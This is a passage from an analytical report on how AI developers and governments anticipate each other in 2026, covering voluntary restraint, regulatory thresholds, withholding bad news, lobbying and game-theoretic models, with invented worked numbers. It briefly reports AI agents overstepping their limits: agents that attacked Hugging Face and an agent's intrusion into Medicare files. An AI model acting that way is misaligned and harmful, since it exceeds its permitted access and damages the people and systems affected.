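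Forecasts of loosely defined events are harder to learn from. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 21 per cent chance of "yes" on the question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covered all of 2026. Trump had signed an order on AI security seven weeks earlier, so most forecasters evidently thought the order didn't count. A planner who read only the question's title could have inferred from the forecast that the government had not yet acted that year.

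Probabilities can also change faster than a department can act on them. In May 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd put the chance of new American export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights that year at about 55 per cent. By December it was 10 per cent. A planner who prepares when the probability exceeds 25 per cent would have done so in the spring and regretted it by the winter, although the number would have fallen anyway as the deadline approached. American policy has also been unusually changeable. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, so a forecaster who relies on its behaviour in one year may be misled in the next.

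Some forecasts are more useful to planners when they estimate a quantity. Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, finds such estimates more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. A hospital that relies on a frontier model could ask how many days the model might be unavailable if the government intervened. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, so a backup that lasts a month would be a reasonable start, whatever the exact chance of another order.

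## Does anticipating each other improve oversight or distort it?

Companies sometimes restrain themselves because they expect a government to step in if they don't. This is called pre-emptive self-regulation, and it aims to make a law less likely or milder. Most research on it concerns pollution. It can give the public some of the benefits of a law without one being passed. But a company that is good at predicting what officials will do can also use that skill to avoid their oversight.

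### Why companies volunteer

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that consumers who want a stricter rule have to organise and lobby for it. If companies voluntarily restrain themselves enough, a law would add too little to be worth the effort.

Suppose a pollution law would be worth 15 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 10. People would campaign, for a net gain of 5. If companies volunteer safeguards worth 6, the law would add only 9, so people don't campaign and end up slightly better off, with 6 instead of 5. In this example, companies must offer at least 5 to prevent a campaign. But this depends on the public knowing what the safeguards are worth. If people think safeguards worth 2 are worth 6, they won't campaign and will get 2 instead of 5. The public could make this mistake about frontier models, because outsiders can seldom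 check how good their safeguards are.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on toxic chemical releases in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership had grown. This fits the theory, but membership may also reflect what customers and employees want, which could push a company to clean up even if no law was likely.

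In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) also found that the threat of legislation made industries in Europe willing to regulate themselves on environmental matters. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the possibility that a government will legislate if an industry does nothing. Such threats don't always work. Niclas Meyer studied intermodal transport, in which freight moves between ships, trains and lorries. The industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and officials had a fair amount of control over the private process, but the threat did not produce the self-regulation the theory predicts.

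Companies may also have their own reasons to volunteer. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Thomas Lyon calls the sudden enthusiasm for voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", but he considers that cutting pollution may also cut costs. AI developers have a similar reason to let government experts test their models, since the experts find flaws for them. Voluntary testing is therefore weak evidence that a developer fears a law.

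Even modest restraint by companies can reduce demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials became less keen on strict environmental rules when they learned of fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

### When restraint pays

Take a company facing a strict law that would cost it 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. The expected cost is 60. Voluntary safeguards would cost 20 and cut the chance to 20 per cent, so the total would be

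20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40,

and they are worth having. But if the government would still act with a probability of 50 per cent, the total is 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, and the company would do better to wait. The break-even point is 40 per cent. The company therefore has to predict two things: how likely officials are to act now, and how much its restraint would change their minds.

The safeguards compare better with doing nothing if they also count towards complying with the law. If all 20 counted, the law would cost only another 80, and with a 50 per cent chance of the law passing, the expected total would be 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60, the same as doing nothing. A developer unsure how officials will respond should therefore favour safeguards that a law would probably require anyway, such as a published framework, over gestures that would not count towards compliance.

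When several companies face the same law, each has a reason to let the others volunteer. Suppose there are five companies, the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing and would cost each of them 100. Volunteering costs a company 20 and cuts that chance by 8 percentage points. If all five volunteer, the chance falls to 20 per cent and each has an expected cost of 40, compared with 60 if none does. But a company that volunteers alone has an expected cost of 72, and if the other four volunteer, the fifth can reduce its expected cost to 28 by not joining them. This may be one reason why developers who accept restraint are eager for it to apply to their competitors.

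### Did restraint work in 2026?

In May 2026, leading AI companies already saw a need to work with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The following month, the government forced two Anthropic models offline, even though government testers had tried one model's safeguards before release. OpenAI showed officials its next models in advance and got a milder request to limit the launch. Cooperation may well have helped OpenAI, but it did not let either company launch as planned.

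Axios' *AI+ Government* described export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines as the building blocks of a "shadow AI policy". Under such a policy, a developer can't easily tell whether its safeguards have cut the chance of government intervention to 20 per cent or only to 50. This uncertainty weakens the incentive to volunteer, though fear of the next order could still make companies cooperate.

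Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework. The accord is very unlikely to have pre-empted a law, because President Trump already opposed binding rules before the companies signed it.

The simple theory doesn't predict that OpenAI would also ask Congress for mandatory rules, as it did three weeks before the accord. The rules would include independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company supported both a House framework and a Senate proposal that was still taking shape, adding "Whatever we can get through", as reported in NDTV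 Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

A company trying only to avoid legislation would not do this, but one trying to avoid something worse might. In the example above, a mild law costing 35 would cost less than voluntary safeguards at 40 if it removed the threat of the strict one. It would also bind the company that had planned to leave the safeguards to the other four. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company may also have concluded that some law was coming anyway. Or it may have thought the rules were needed, since its request fits all of these explanations.

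### Staying below a threshold

Predictable rules are easier to avoid because companies can plan around them. French labour law places extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found a surprising number of companies just below that size, presumably because some had chosen to stay small.

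Companies also redesign their products to qualify for easier rules. Japan set fuel economy targets that became easier in steps as cars got heavier. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that carmakers had added weight to some models to reach the next step, even though heavier cars use more fuel.

An AI developer could do something similar by cutting a training run short. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company planning a run of 1.05×10^26 would have to give up only about 5 per cent of its compute, but one planning 4×10^26 would have to give up three-quarters and would probably choose to meet the requirements instead. Avoidance should therefore be most common among models planned to be just over the threshold, so the most powerful models would mostly stay covered. Avoidance is more worrying if a company can keep a model's abilities while cutting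 its training compute, for example by distilling a larger model.

No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a model or its revenue small to avoid an AI threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find. French researchers could count thousands of companies, but only a handful of AI models have passed 10^26 operations, and outsiders usually have to estimate the compute. A developer that trained a model with 9×10^25 operations might have been trying to avoid the state laws, or it might have run out of budget or wanted a model that was cheaper to run. Internal plans from before and after a law passed would be much better evidence than the size of the finished model.

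The rules limit the temptation to keep models small to avoid regulation. In California, New York and Illinois, the main duties fall on the developer, so a company that has already trained one model above the threshold gains little by keeping the next one below it. The EU classifies each model separately, which gives a company more reason to stay under the threshold, but the European Commission can still designate a smaller model if it seems dangerous enough.

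The classified benchmark in the June order makes deliberate avoidance harder, because a developer can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. The public threshold that De Mooy proposes would make avoidance somewhat more tempting again, so officials would also need to be able to examine models that fall below it.

### Withholding bad news

A developer that finds something alarming has to predict what officials will do with the information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a dangerous result brings a 30 per cent chance of an intervention costing 100, so the expected cost is 30. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 20 per cent chance that officials find out anyway, and they then impose measures costing 130. The expected cost of silence is

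0.2 × 130 = 26,

so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. If the chance of discovery rose to 25 per cent, silence would cost 32.5 and the company would report. Officials could get the same result by reacting less harshly to companies that come forward. If reporting brought only a 20 per cent chance of intervention, it would cost 20.

Anthropic has told investors that regulators use its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, which is good evidence that this incentive exists. It is less clear whether any frontier developer has acted on it. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion into Medicare files, but a company that had no procedure for telling a foreign government would also be slow to report. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI was trying to hide the breach.

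Developers also sometimes volunteer bad news when they expect scrutiny. OpenAI reported two more security breaches hours after officials briefed companies on the new review framework in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Outsiders can't tell how often developers stay silent, however, because they only hear about problems that somebody reports or discovers.

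Governments can restrict information too. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until US officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to some US organisations. Britain lost information because Anthropic cooperated with the United States, so a British official who took Anthropic's withholding of the model as a sign of bad news could easily have been wrong.

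Whistleblower protection and independent testing make silence less attractive by raising the chance that officials find out. Journalists can do this too. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study whether press coverage can partly replace formal regulation. But journalists could learn little about the June framework, so they would have struggled to notice if a company had misled its reviewers.

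### The push to review everybody's models

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over a rule that it serves them instead of the public. A company can use capture to weaken a rule or to support a strict one that burdens smaller competitors more. If a government review costs $5 million in staff time, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 5 per cent for one earning $100 million.

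In July 2026, while officials were finishing the review framework, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both quietly lobbying for the review to cover competitors that lagged behind them, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, as well as their own models. They were also warning about Chinese open-source models. The two companies' leaders can't stand each other, and The Information attributed their unlikely alliance to "self-preservation".

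There is a reasonable case for what they wanted. If a model can break into a hospital's network, it matters little who trained it. A review that covered only volunteers would also delay them while other companies released similar models unchecked, which is the free-riding problem from the earlier example. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in early July that officials were still negotiating voluntary standards for releasing models, so any developer could in principle have declined.

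Self-interest explains the same lobbying just as well. OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff who dealt with government testers, so a wider review would have burdened them less than a competitor starting from nothing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set standards for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). In September, two months after the lobbying over the review, AI companies were requesting an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that they were "asking for barriers to entry" and that it sounded like "moat digging". His suspicion also applies to the earlier lobbying. Lehane replied that OpenAI saw no need for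 an exemption, and pointed out that airlines also cooperate on safety.

The two companies did not agree on everything. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic had backed weeks earlier. Two days after that article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an argument for open models, and OpenAI joined Meta, Microsoft and Google in signing a letter supporting them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Signing the letter seems inconsistent with a simple plan to shut out open models, although a company can support American open models and still want restrictions on Chinese ones.

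A leading company would want its competitors reviewed whether it was motivated by fairness or self-interest, so a better test is whether it supports a rule that burdens it more than them. Anthropic's support for the stronger Massachusetts bill is modest evidence in its favour, because the bill would presumably apply to Anthropic too. Supporting public criteria or help with smaller companies' compliance costs would be more convincing than general statements about a level playing field.

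The lobbying seems to have had limited success. The framework stayed voluntary, and its reported focus on top-tier American models would leave out many of the companies that were behind.

The way officials wrote the framework left plenty of room for capture, whatever the two companies intended. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to an arrangement the public could not see. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the guests included some smaller companies as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The division was therefore partly between invited and uninvited companies. Semafor noted a worry that uninvited companies might not opt in because they knew too little about the review.

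In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected in May that a review designed with the companies under review would lack independence. She also reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, which supports the argument that officials need the companies' expertise. But officials can consult companies about how to test a model without letting them help decide whose models to test. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Such a body could afford better staff than CAISI, but it would need protection against funders who threatened to withhold money.

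Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, companies sometimes lobby for inefficient rules because they can then profit from being "good citizens" under them. A developer known for its safety work might gain from a weak law because it would stand out more by exceeding it. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill say the bill falls short of the company's own framework. If they are right, that would fit the theory, but Anthropic may instead have asked for what it thought Congress might pass.

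### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

A forecast of intervention can change the behaviour of the people it concerns. Suppose officials intervene against 10 per cent of companies that are open with them and 90 per cent of companies they catch hiding something, and that they always catch them. Suppose also that the share of companies that hide problems equals the published forecast of intervention, f, because frightened companies say less. The actual rate of intervention is then

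0.1 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f = 0.1 + 0.8f.

If forecasters publish 20 per cent, the rate is 26 per cent. If they raise the forecast to match, the rate rises again, and this continues until both reach 50 per cent. The forecast is then accurate, but the rate would have been 10 per cent if companies had ignored it and stayed open. A good forecasting record therefore can't show that a forecast did no harm.

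The numbers are invented and the response is extreme, but *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* raises a similar worry about a government AI project. It warns that overconfident claims about such a project could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by leading other countries to start their own, which could set off an arms race. Trump's fear that China would use a slowdown to get ahead could work in the same way. If Chinese officials expect the United States to keep racing and speed up China's own work in response, each government will see the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

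Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. A company that takes a 40 per cent chance of intervention seriously might fix the problem that worried officials, and the forecast would then look too high. The effect depends on whether the reader can change the outcome. A developer that learns officials distrust its safeguards can improve them, but if it hears that they will probably seize the company whatever it does, it mainly has a reason to be secretive.

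There is little sign so far that published probabilities have improved or distorted AI oversight. Predictions by influential people probably matter more. When Anthropic said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, it gave officials a reason to watch its next model closely. But Mythos's hacking ability was real, and the government might have reacted the same way if it had discovered that ability in its own tests.

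### What the game-theoretic models leave out

Several recent papers describe AI oversight as a game in which each player chooses its best response to the others. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation? (2025)* has language models play the users, developers and regulators in a game. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The regulator uses resources to enforce the rules but benefits when it catches a developer breaking them.

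A user who trusts a safe system gains a benefit b. If the system is unsafe, the user gets εb instead, where ε is at most 1 and can be negative. With b = 10 and ε = −0.5, an unsafe system costs the user 5. If avoiding AI altogether is worth nothing either way, and q is the chance that the developer complied, trust pays when

10q − 5(1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/3.

In one version of the game, users know the regulator's reputation in advance and base their decisions on it. This reasonably describes a regulator that publishes its findings. American users in late 2026 had much less information, because the review framework was secret and CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

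The model's choice between complying and not complying also doesn't match what happened in June 2026. No published rule had specified how narrow a jailbreak had to be, so Anthropic could not simply choose to comply. The model treats each player as the average of a large population, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the government singled one out. Officials also disagreed with each other about Fable 5, which the model can't represent with an average regulator.

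*Media and responsible AI governance (2025)* is closer to the American debate. Its regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or requires verification before deployment, while commentators investigate what developers claim. The White House did neither consistently, since it offered a voluntary review but kept the power to stop a model by other means. This gives developers a reason to cooperate but leaves them unsure how much cooperation is enough.

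The most useful of these models for legislators may be *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation (2025)*. In it, a regulator sets minimum safety standards, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue. The paper finds that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the general-purpose developer can do less safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference. This order of moves matches the EU and state laws, where legislators set the rules before a company trains its AI model, but not the Fable 5 directive, which came three days after the launch. The paper also assumes that the players can measure safety, whereas Anthropic and the government could not agree on how dangerous a single jailbreak was.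 A model of that dispute would have to let officials change the standard after the launch and let the developer guess beforehand how likely that was.
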